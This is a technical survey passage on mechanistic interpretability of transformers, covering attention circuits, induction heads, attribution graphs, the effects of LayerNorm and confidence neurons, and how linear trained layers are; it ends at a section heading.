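An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each has its own matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, and an output matrix W_O that turns its result into a vector the size of the residual stream. These matrices only ever act in pairs. Apart from the constant √d, the score for tokens i and j is

xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ,  with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K,

and the head adds to token i's vector the sum

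Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ,  with W_OV = W_O W_V.

W_QK determines which tokens the head attends to, and W_OV determines what it copies from them. These products are more meaningful than the separate matrices. For example, doubling W_Q and halving W_K leaves W_QK, and therefore the model's output, unchanged.

In a model with one attention layer, let W_E be the matrix that gives each token its starting vector, and W_U the matrix that turns a final vector into scores for the next token. The scores after token i are then a sum of contributions from separate paths. The direct path, W_U W_E, depends only on the current token and can store facts such as "Obama" often following "Barack". Each head adds a path from every token j it attends to, with effect αᵢⱼ W_U W_OV W_E, where αᵢⱼ is the head's attention weight from i to j and W_OV is the product of its output and value matrices.

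The matrix W_U W_OV W_E is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. It lists how much attending to one token raises the score of another. A similar table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, lists how strongly each token attends to each other token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the model to understanding a giant linear regression. The tables leave no hidden algorithm to find, but they have far too many entries for anyone to remember.

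The tables still explain some odd behaviour. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" in "keep … in mind" and of "bay" in "keep … at bay". In both cases it attends to "keep", and W_OV receives no information about whether the current token is "in" or "at". The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

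"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" found that most heads in a one-layer model copied tokens, meaning that attending to a token made the same token more likely to come next. The paper detected copying by checking whether the eigenvalues of W_U W_OV W_E were mostly positive, which was true of 10 of the 12 heads. Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but not proof. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's score.

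### Paths through two layers

With one head in each of two layers, four paths lead to the output:

| Path | Attention factor | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | W_U W_E |
| First head only | α¹ | W_U W_OV¹ W_E |
| Second head only | α² | W_U W_OV² W_E |
| First head, then second | α²α¹ | W_U W_OV² W_OV¹ W_E |

Suppose a head in the second layer, at token 4, gives token 3 a weight of 0.5, and a head in the first layer, at token 3, gives token 2 a weight of 0.8. Token 2 then reaches the output at token 4 through token 3 with a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A model with two layers of 12 heads has 169 paths from input to output, and 144 of them pass through two heads. When Elhage and colleagues removed all the two-head paths from a trained model while holding its attention weights fixed, the loss changed little.

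The first layer matters more through its effect on where the second layer attends. Take a text that contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again. A first-layer head that attends to the previous token adds W_OV¹ x_Aunt to the vector for "Sally". The second-layer score between the later "Aunt" and "Sally" then includes two terms:

x_Auntᵀ W_QK² x_Sally + x_Auntᵀ W_QK² W_OV¹ x_Aunt.

If the product W_QK² W_OV¹ gives high scores to matching tokens, the second term is large because "Aunt" appears on both sides. The second head then attends to "Sally", and if its W_OV copies tokens, it raises the score of "Sally" as the next word. Elhage and colleagues call this second head an induction head. It can continue any repeated sequence, even one whose words never appeared together in training.

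They found these heads by comparing, for each pair of heads in different layers, the size of the product of their matrices with the size of the matrices themselves. Several second-layer heads combined strongly with a single first-layer head, which mostly attended to the previous token. They then tested the heads by giving the model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics don't help with such text, but the heads still attended to the token that had come after an earlier occurrence of the current token.

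A software error, discovered later, affected the original measurements. The corrected measurements confirm the link to the previous-token head and show that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Freezing attention hides this mechanism. Suppose the second head attends over four tokens, and "Sally" has a score of 5 while the others have 0. "Sally" then receives 98% of the attention. If changing the first "Aunt" to "Uncle" removes the match, the score for "Sally" falls to 0 and its share of the attention falls to 25%. With the attention weights frozen, its share stays at 98%. The frozen model correctly attributes the prediction to "Sally", but it leaves out the earlier "Aunt", which made the head attend mostly to "Sally".

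### Singular vectors as lists of words

Singular value decomposition gives a shorter summary of a head than a table of 2.5 billion entries. It expresses W_OV as a sum of terms σuvᵀ. Each term measures how much of the direction v is present in the input and writes σ times that amount along the direction u. Multiplying u by W_U gives a score for each token. In GPT-2 medium, the highest-scoring tokens for many of the leading directions form recognisable groups of related words.

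Golden decoded singular vectors in the same way, but from matrices that were valid for only one text. The singular vectors of W_OV describe what a head can copy from any text, but not how often it does so. *Beyond Components* (2025) finds that different singular directions of one head can carry out independent computations, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) applies singular value decomposition to feed-forward weight matrices.

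Singular vectors are perpendicular, but the directions a model uses may not be. Singular vectors are also not unique when singular values are equal. For example, if a matrix doubles every vector in a plane, any two perpendicular directions in that plane can be its singular vectors. When two singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can mix their directions. An unreadable list of words therefore does not show that the head does nothing recognisable.

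### Feed-forward layers

Feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. We can write such a layer much like an attention head, as a sum of fixed matrices multiplied by numbers that depend on the text. Each unit contributes a rank-one matrix, and the number multiplying it is the unit's gate. But a layer has thousands of units, each with a separate gate for every token, and Elhage and colleagues found most units hard to interpret.

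One solution is to change the layer. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study layers of the form

P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)),

which multiply two linear functions of the input entry by entry. This is SwiGLU without the Swish. The output along any chosen direction is a quadratic function xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights. Its eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ split the output exactly:

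xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)².

XOR, which no deep linear network can learn, shows how this works. With bits and labels written as −1 and 1, XOR is −x₁x₂, which equals ¼(x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(x₁ + x₂)². One eigenvector measures how much the bits differ, and the other measures how much they agree. The formula holds for every input because nothing is frozen.

In a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues found that only a few eigenvalues per digit were large. The leading eigenvectors looked like pen strokes, and keeping just a handful of them lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. In models trained without regularisation, the eigenvectors concentrated on isolated pixels near the edges, a sign of overfitting. Pearce and colleagues also used eigenvectors to construct images that fooled the classifier, which shows that the eigenvectors affect its decisions.

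In language modelling, Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers reach the same loss as SwiGLU for equal training time, and a slightly higher loss for equal data. But the method cannot analyse an existing model that uses another activation function. It is also harder to apply to deeper models, since two bilinear layers in sequence compute a polynomial of degree four, which a single matrix Q cannot represent.

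*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also changes the model, by training it with most weights set to zero. This makes its circuits easier to read but reduces its capability.

### Interference weights

Another approach keeps the original model and builds a substitute, called a transcoder, for each feed-forward layer. The transcoder is wider than the original layer and is trained to reproduce its output with only a few units active at a time. Researchers call these units features because many respond to a recognisable property of the text. Multiplying the matrices between two features gives a "virtual weight", the direct effect of one on the other.

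Even when every feature is perfectly understandable, many virtual weights can be misleading. For example, three feature directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other. If they are 120 degrees apart, a layer that reads the first with weight 1 also reads the other two with weight −0.5, whether or not this is useful. Such side effects are widespread in language models, which represent many more features than the residual stream has dimensions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) use the term "interference weights" for connections that either don't help the model's predictions or make them worse. When they trained two small networks on the same task from different random starts, only the useful weights agreed.

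*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives examples from a one-layer transformer trained on text, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens but only 256 dimensions in its residual stream. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it usually has little effect because other paths lower the score of "utions".

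Size alone therefore does not separate useful weights from interference. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were among the most helpful. Turner and colleagues instead estimated how much each weight changes the output probabilities on real text. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by 0.01, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

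The pruned model is still complicated. Writing out all the virtual weights expanded 2.9 million parameters to 331 million, so the remaining 15% comes to about 50 million. Nearly half of the virtual weights in a random sample were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues suspect that a much sparser description would require different features.

### Attribution graphs

Interference is less of a problem on a single text, where most features are inactive. This is a major reason why *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) draws a separate graph for each prompt. It uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones.

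One method freezes the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values for a given prompt, and adds a fixed error term wherever a transcoder fails to reproduce a layer's output. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt. Its only remaining nonlinear step is the threshold that a feature's input must pass before the feature becomes active.

An arrow from feature s to feature t has the value

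(activation of s) × (weight from s to t),

where the weight adds up all the linear paths between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. An activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 give an arrow of 1.5. The arrows into a feature, including those from the tokens and error terms, add up to its input before the threshold. Golden's detached Jacobian also freezes attention and normalisation, but it passes through the feed-forward layers by freezing their gates, whereas here the paths stop at features that a reader can inspect.

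In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95. The graph shows one group of features computing the last digit and others computing the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is still roughly the right size and has the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

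An exact match on the original prompt is not evidence for the graph, since the error terms guarantee it. Ameisen and colleagues report several more demanding tests, mostly on an 18-layer model:

- With the transcoder in place of the feed-forward layers, and without error terms or freezing, the most likely next token was the same as the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They had left out easy prompts, on which the original model was very confident.
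- In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back through features to the input tokens. The rest came from error terms.
- The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing features from the original model.
- When they changed an activation in both the frozen and the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects.

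The graphs identify important features and nearby effects reasonably well, but they are poor at predicting the result of an intervention many layers later. Ameisen and colleagues treat them as hypotheses to test. The method fails completely on some prompts. For a request for malware written in scrambled letters, the graph consisted almost entirely of error terms at the scrambled words, so it could not show why the model refused.

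The graphs also do not explain why a head attended where it did. For the "Aunt Sally" sentence, the graph has an arrow from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but nothing about the earlier "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because of the "B" in the list of options, but not how the model identified B as correct. The interventions on individual prompts could not reveal this gap, because Ameisen and colleagues also held attention at its original values in those experiments.

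### Tracing attention back to features

Before the softmax, an attention score is linear in each of the two tokens' vectors. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. A pair with directions f and g and activations a and b contributes ab fᵀ W_QK g. With 100 active features in each token there are 10,000 pairs, but one can sort them by the size of their contributions.

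Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add this calculation to attribution graphs and work out how much of each arrow passes through each head. To keep the number of paths manageable, they use features of the residual stream at every layer, so no arrow crosses more than one attention layer. But this makes effects through feed-forward layers nonlinear.

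In the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to B because option B's text carried a "correct answer" feature. Moving this feature to another option changed the model's answer. For the "Aunt Sally" sentence, removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the score calculation in 3–10% of the heads made the model give common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". When the attention in all other heads was frozen, fewer than half as many heads were enough, which suggests that other heads otherwise compensate.

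The method also found a mechanism for answering questions such as whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the inputs to these heads' scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall the banana's colour first and then compare.

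However, a large contribution to a score does not always affect attention, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Suppose two tokens have scores of 5 and 3, so the first receives 88% of the attention. One pair of features contributes 3 to both scores, and another contributes 2 to the first score only. Removing the larger contribution leaves the attention unchanged, while removing the smaller one splits it equally. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of competing tokens, but have no automatic way to find which ones matter.

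*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) includes the softmax in the calculation. Its method, ACC++, splits a token's vector into the outputs of earlier components, then splits each output along the singular directions of W_QK. It ranks the pieces by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them one at a time, recomputing the softmax, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces form the explanation of the attention weight, and ACC++ then repeats the process for the earlier heads that produced them.

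An earlier version of the method, in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025), used a linear substitute for the softmax. For sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary", the average explanation in Gemma-2 2B shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections in the earlier version to 87 components and 215 connections in the later one. Part of this reduction probably comes from the finer splitting of the vectors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the softmax.

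Franco and colleagues also used a language model to describe each piece in words and test the descriptions on other texts. By their statistical criterion, 63% of the pieces were interpretable in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. In GPT-2 small, the same head copied the correct name whichever name came first, but it received different information depending on the order. When the correct name came second, four earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair. When the correct name came first, the head relied on more general cues about repeated structure.

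*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) compares covariances to split the space of queries and keys into interpretable parts, each with only a few directions. An attention score is high when features of the query and the key align within these parts. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) applies the one-layer model's tables to features instead of tokens, and describes a head's behaviour as weighted rules about which pairs of features raise or lower an output feature. Feed-forward layers remain an obstacle even for ACC++, which can identify a feed-forward layer as the source of a signal that directs attention but cannot trace what caused the layer to produce it.

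## What changes when normalisation is put back?

Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their tables, and Ameisen and colleagues held its divisors fixed in their attribution graphs. A real transformer computes a new divisor for every token, usually before each attention and feed-forward layer and again before the final scores. This division is the only part of LayerNorm that is not affine.

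### What merges with the weights

Subtracting the mean from a vector with d entries is the same as multiplying it by the matrix C = I − **11**ᵀ/d, where **1** is a column of ones. Applying the gain γ is multiplication by a diagonal matrix. If the next layer multiplies by W and adds b, it computes

W LayerNorm(x) + b = (1/s) W diag(γ) C x + (Wβ + b),  with s = √(σ² + ε).

The matrix W diag(γ) C and the vector Wβ + b are the same for every text, so one can compute them in advance and drop the centring, gain and bias. Only the division by s remains, because s depends on x. LayerNorm and RMSNorm then both divide a vector by its own size.

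Merging the gain leaves the network's function unchanged, but a network without gains trains differently. In *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained 120-million-parameter language models with and without gains. Removing the gains raised the final loss by 0.028 at the same learning rate, and by 0.015 after retuning the rate. Extra layers in a deep linear network affect training similarly.

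### One divisor for the whole vector

In the earlier example, RMSNorm divides (3, 4) by 3.54, which gives (0.85, 1.13). The output for (6, 8) is the same because the divisor doubles too. If the divisor were frozen at 3.54, the output for (6, 8) would be (1.70, 2.26).

Freezing the normalisation also removes the effect of each input on the other outputs. Changing the input from (3, 4) to (4, 4) gives an output of (1, 1), so the second output falls from 1.13 to 1 even though the second input stayed the same. The frozen version gives (1.13, 1.13), leaving the second output unchanged.

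The final normalisation acts on the sum of the outputs of all the model's components, so they share one divisor. Suppose the divisor is the root mean square of the summed vector, component A outputs (3, 0), and component B outputs (0, 4). If a token's score, or logit, is the first entry of the normalised vector, it equals 0.85. Direct logit attribution splits this score among the components while holding the divisor fixed, so it assigns all 0.85 to A and nothing to B. But removing B reduces the divisor from 3.54 to 2.12, which raises the score to 1.41. B had therefore lowered the score by 0.57 by increasing the divisor.

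Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the general rule. If removing a component changes the divisor from S to S′, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution.

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a score of 10, and removing it shrinks the divisor from S to S′, with S/S′ = 1.02. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The drop is more than a third smaller than the head's contribution because the 2% change in the divisor rescales the whole score.

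Self-repair is the tendency of a model's later parts to compensate when researchers remove a component. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of it to LayerNorm. They replaced the output of one attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M with its output on unrelated text. On the tokens where the head had contributed most, LayerNorm's divisor shrank in 91% of cases, possibly because the outputs of components that favour the same token point in similar directions, so removing one shortens the sum.

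### Confidence neurons

Some units in language models act much like component B. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied units in the last feed-forward layer that have large outgoing weights but hardly affect the scores directly. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the 768 singular values of W_U, the matrix that produces the scores, are close to zero, and these units write almost entirely along the corresponding directions. The units make the final vector longer, which increases the divisor and shrinks all the scores together.

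Two tokens with scores of 4 and 0 have probabilities of 98% and 2%. Halving the scores changes the probabilities to 88% and 12%, so the same token still comes first but the prediction is less confident. Researchers therefore call units that rescale scores in this way confidence neurons, or entropy neurons, since entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the possible tokens.

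To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each unit's activation at its average and measured the change in loss, first letting the divisor respond and then freezing it. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen units, but for six confidence neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect on loss, and in some cases most of it. Direct logit attribution would therefore greatly underestimate the importance of these neurons.

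Confidence neurons seem to protect against confident mistakes. When GPT-2 small reads the same 100 tokens twice, its induction heads make it very confident the second time. Preventing one confidence neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average made the model even more confident, lowering the entropy of its predictions by up to a further 70%. In ordinary text, this neuron slightly increases the loss on correct predictions but reduces it when the model is confidently wrong.

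Stolfo and colleagues found confidence neurons in models from several families, including LLaMA2 7B. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that these neurons are nearly the same before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Most tokens in GPT-2 have similar divisors, which suggests that a constant might work as well. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced all the divisors in GPT-2 small with constants at once, which broke the model so badly that further training could not repair it. Replacing them gradually, with some training after each change, worked.

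Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the divisor with its current average over tokens, one block at a time, and trained for a few steps after each replacement. They started with the inputs to the feed-forward layers, then did the inputs to the attention layers, and replaced the final normalisation last. They also added a training penalty to make the spread of the vectors more similar across tokens. For GPT-2 small, the whole process took 300 steps and about 157 million tokens.

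The table gives the cross-entropy loss on a varied text collection, excluding passages that contain tokens absent from the fine-tuning data.

| GPT-2 model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The models without LayerNorm had a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the original models, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 2.5% to 9%. Part of this increase comes from the fine-tuning itself. Compared with models that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm, the increase was about 0.06 for the two smaller models and 0.01 to 0.02 for the two larger ones. Longer fine-tuning did not eliminate this difference. For scale, Heimersheim roughly estimates that a loss difference of 0.05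 is equivalent to shrinking GPT-2 small by a fifth.

### The error in direct logit attribution

Baroni and colleagues used these models to measure how far direct logit attribution differs from a head's true direct effect. To find the true effect, they subtracted the head's output from the final vector, recomputed the last normalisation, and recorded the change in the correct token's score. In the original GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. It was 58% in the model fine-tuned with LayerNorm and 0% in the model fine-tuned without it.

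The 0% follows from algebra, since every remaining step from the final vector to the scores is linear. The 49% error comes entirely from one division, because the calculation leaves every other layer unchanged, and it is large enough to make the attributions for individual heads unreliable.

The size of the error also depends on how one defines the true effect. In the example with components A and B, the attributions of 0.85 and 0 add up to the score, but the effects of removing each component, 0.85 and −0.57, do not. Deleting a head's output can change the divisor more than replacing it with the head's output on another text. Rushing and Nanda found that deleting the output of a head that had contributed positively to the correct token's score sometimes raised that score. Replacing the output instead would therefore probably give an error below 49%.

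Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. Removing LayerNorm did not improve these estimates, so other nonlinear steps probably limit the method.

### What the altered models lost

Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 medium became overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 0.019 to 0.034. Its confidence neurons kept their large weights but no longer had any effect. Fixing the top three at their average values lowered entropy by more than 3% in the original model and not at all in the model without LayerNorm. This strongly supports the explanation that these neurons work through LayerNorm's divisor.

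Losing these neurons does not explain the whole difference. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three in the version of GPT-2 small they had fine-tuned with LayerNorm, its entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but a loss difference of about 0.06 remained. Removing LayerNorm hardly changed the entropy of GPT-2 XL, and disabling its top three confidence neurons had the opposite effect from that in the smaller models.

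On the unfiltered text collection, GPT-2 XL's average loss without LayerNorm was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model. Three passages out of 10,000 caused almost all of this increase. The extreme errors began at characters such as tabs, which never occurred in the fine-tuning data, and the loss on some single tokens exceeded a million. A final LayerNorm limits how large any score can become, because it gives every vector nearly the same length before the gain, and replacing it with a constant divisor removes that limit.

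The vector for the first token of a text also changed. In the original GPT-2 medium, its length grows from about 500 to 3,600, far longer than the vectors of other tokens. Normalisation keeps this length from affecting the layers that use the vector, but dividing by a constant would not. In the altered model, the length stayed between about 300 and 500. The extra penalty encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without it.

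Many attention heads give the first token a large share of their attention, and most of this behaviour does not depend on the token's extreme length. Without that length, the proportion of heads that gave the token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%.

### Does the original model need the division?

Heimersheim concludes that LayerNorm does not play an important role in language modelling, and that freezing its divisors probably hides no important behaviour. The experiments support the first conclusion for GPT-2, since a network of the same size can predict text almost as well without the division. The second is doubtful, because the original model stops working if all its divisors are made constant, and fine-tuning changes the weights to make up for this. The original model's confidence neurons also depend on the divisor responding to them.

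A finding about an altered model may therefore not hold for the original. Heimersheim leaves open whether such findings carry over, and Baroni and colleagues recommend caution when using altered models as substitutes. The altered models can still be useful to study for themselves, because they are working language models with one fewer kind of nonlinearity.

### The special role of the last normalisation

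Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed normalisation from all the chosen layers at once by fading it out. Each layer computes

g × (normalised vector) + (1 − g) × (vector times a fixed scale),

and g falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during training.

The last normalisation is harder to remove than the others. With it in place, lengthening the final vector does not change the scores, so the gradient does not favour a longer vector. Without it, training can lower the loss on a correct prediction just by lengthening the vector. For example, raising the correct token's score from 2 to 4 while the only other token's score stays at 0 cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. In experiments without this normalisation, the scores grew rapidly unless a penalty kept the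 vector's length near a fixed target.

This may help explain the overconfidence in the earlier experiments, where the penalty made tokens similar to one another but did not fix their absolute size. With a fixed target, GPT-2 XL without normalisation had a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered collection instead of 130. The two procedures also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the fixed target caused the improvement.

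Kanavalau and colleagues also trained small models, with up to 30 million parameters, from scratch on simple stories. Gradually removing all the normalisation raised the loss by 0.8% to 1.8%. These models still had normalisation at the start of training, when training is especially prone to instability.

### Training without normalisation

A network trained without normalisation from the start seems to need another nonlinear step instead. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced normalisation in an image classifier with a learned linear scaling, and training failed. When they clipped the scaling's output to a fixed range, the classifier trained to about 82% accuracy, almost the same as with LayerNorm.

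Derf, the best of the replacements tested, applies an S-shaped curve to each entry instead of normalising. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 2.94 with either Derf or LayerNorm, and 2.97 with Dynamic Tanh, an earlier S-shaped replacement. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026) reports that Dynamic Tanh matches RMSNorm in models with at least 34 billion parameters but falls behind in smaller ones.

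These results suggest that training needs a limit on large values but not necessarily a shared divisor. If an S-shaped curve were applied to each entry separately, changing (3, 4) to (4, 4) would not affect the second output. But two components that write to the same entry would still interact, because applying the curve to their sum generally gives a different result from applying it to each and adding the results. Splitting the model's scores among components would therefore still require an approximation.

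The division may be useful for some tasks. Power iteration, for example, rescales its vector after each multiplication by the matrix. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a transformer layer without LayerNorm cannot learn this step exactly, even when it is trained on the correct result of each step.

### More divisors in newer models

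Baroni and colleagues left newer models for future work, and Kanavalau and colleagues also used GPT-2 for their tests on pretrained models. Some newer models contain more normalisation than GPT-2. Gemma 3, as Wang and colleagues describe, also normalises the queries and keys inside attention, and normalises the output of each attention and feed-forward layer before adding it to the residual stream.

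With normalisation restored, the matrix W_QK alone no longer determines attention scores, because the model also divides each query and key by its own size. The heads in a layer also share a divisor, which is applied to their combined output before it reaches the residual stream. Doubling the output of every head would therefore leave the layer's contribution almost unchanged, whereas the contribution would double if the divisor were frozen.

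## How close to linear are trained transformer layers?

Attention, activation functions and normalisation make a transformer nonlinear, but training could still produce weights for which the nonlinearity hardly matters. Some researchers suspect that deep networks are almost linear in their internal features, because simple linear methods work better than one might expect. For example, people can steer a model by adding a vector to its activations, remove a concept by erasing a few directions, and combine fine-tuned models by adding their task vectors. A more sceptical explanation is that researchers find mostly linear structure because most of their tools are linear.

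"Almost linear" can mean that concepts correspond to directions in a network's activations, that each layer is close to a linear map, or that the whole network is. The claim about the whole network is false, since a linear network cannot compute XOR. The claims about concepts and layers are independent. For example, a network can store the XOR of two bits along a single direction even though the layer that computed it is not linear, and a linear layer can pass on a concept that has no single direction.

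*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. Days of the week are a counterexample to the strong version, because language models arrange them in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for language models but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some concepts, such as sentiment and refusal. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) adds that storing features as directions does not guarantee that a linear map can recover them.

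### Addition is not linearity

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of all the layers' outputs. But John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that a vector added at one layer affects the final vector nonlinearly. Adding a vector at layer 5, for example, changes the input to every later layer, and their outputs change nonlinearly in response.

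In a layer that computes x + ReLU(x − 1), adding 1 to an input of 0 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an input of 1 raises it by 2. The residual connection passes on the added 1 in both cases, while the ReLU's contribution depends on the starting input.

Hewitt also notes that the same description fits networks without residual connections. In such a network, each layer's vector is a weighted sum of all the outputs so far, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the others. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors often works, perhaps because residual connections help training find functions that respond well to addition. But the architecture alone doesn't show that a method will work, so each method should be tested.

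Some experiments show responses that are far from linear. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed a model's activations after the first layer from those for one prompt to those for another. In trained models, the output hardly changed over large "stable regions" and then changed sharply at a boundary. The path between two prompts typically crossed one boundary, but hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign along the way, so these regions are much larger than the polytopes on which a ReLU network is exactly affine. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar effect, which is stronger when more layers lie between the change and the measurement.

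The size of the change matters as well. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) found that later layers in LLaMA-2-7B absorbed a random disturbance but did not absorb one a hundred times smaller. The paper's explanation is that the model responds almost linearly to the smaller disturbance, while the larger one triggers the nonlinear effects of normalisation, softmax and the activation functions.

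### How a linearity score can reach 0.99

The best-known evidence that layers are almost linear comes from Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They collected the residual stream's vectors before and after each block, which consists of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Let X and Y be the matrices of these vectors, with the averages subtracted and each matrix scaled to a total size of 1. Their linearity score is

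1 − min_A |XA − Y|²,

where |·|² is the sum of squared entries and A can be any matrix. This equals the share of variance that a least-squares fit explains, or R². The scores were close to 1 in every model they tested, including models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families.

The residual connection accounts for much of this apparent linearity. Suppose the stream has a variance of 100 and a block adds an output with a variance of 1 that no linear map of the input can predict. The variance after the block is 101, and copying the input explains 100 of it, which gives a score of 0.99. If we subtract the input and fit only what the block adds, the score is 0.

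When Razzhigaev and colleagues made this correction, the scores dropped significantly. They also found that each block's output is small compared with the stream, which is when copying produces a high score. The claim in their title therefore describes the stream better than the layers.

An experiment by Razzhigaev and colleagues suggests that a model can benefit from less linear layers. They trained small models with a penalty that pushed the vectors of successive layers to point in similar directions. The layers became less linear, as measured after subtracting each layer's input from its output, and a 650-million-parameter model's average score on a set of language tests rose from 43.3 to 46.1. They hypothesise that the model compensated for the similarity by relying more on nonlinear processing.

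Copying does not explain all of the linear structure. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted a matrix from each layer of GPT-2 and BERT to every later layer and compared it with leaving the vector unchanged. The fitted matrix was consistently better, and in BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words, the unchanged vector was useless between most layers. Yet matrices from GPT-2's early layers to its last layer matched the full model's most likely next token in only 28% to 45% of cases. These predictions also omit information that later attention layers would have brought in from other tokens.

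Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021), in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, had already corrected for another source of inflated scores. They measured the cosine similarity between a component's outputs and the linear predictions. If all the outputs point in roughly the same direction, even a constant prediction does well. They therefore subtracted the average similarity c of random pairs of outputs and rescaled the result:

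corrected score = (score − c) / (1 − c).

With c = 0.6, the correction reduces a score of 0.8 to 0.5. In BERT, the corrected scores for feed-forward layers were lowest in the middle of the network. When Zhao and colleagues replaced these layers with linear fits, starting from the last, and fine-tuned the model, it did about as badly as when they removed the layers. They conclude that only the nonlinear part of a feed-forward layer matters for performance. Fine-tuning might also explain the result, by letting the remaining layers take over the linear part.

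### Feed-forward layers one at a time

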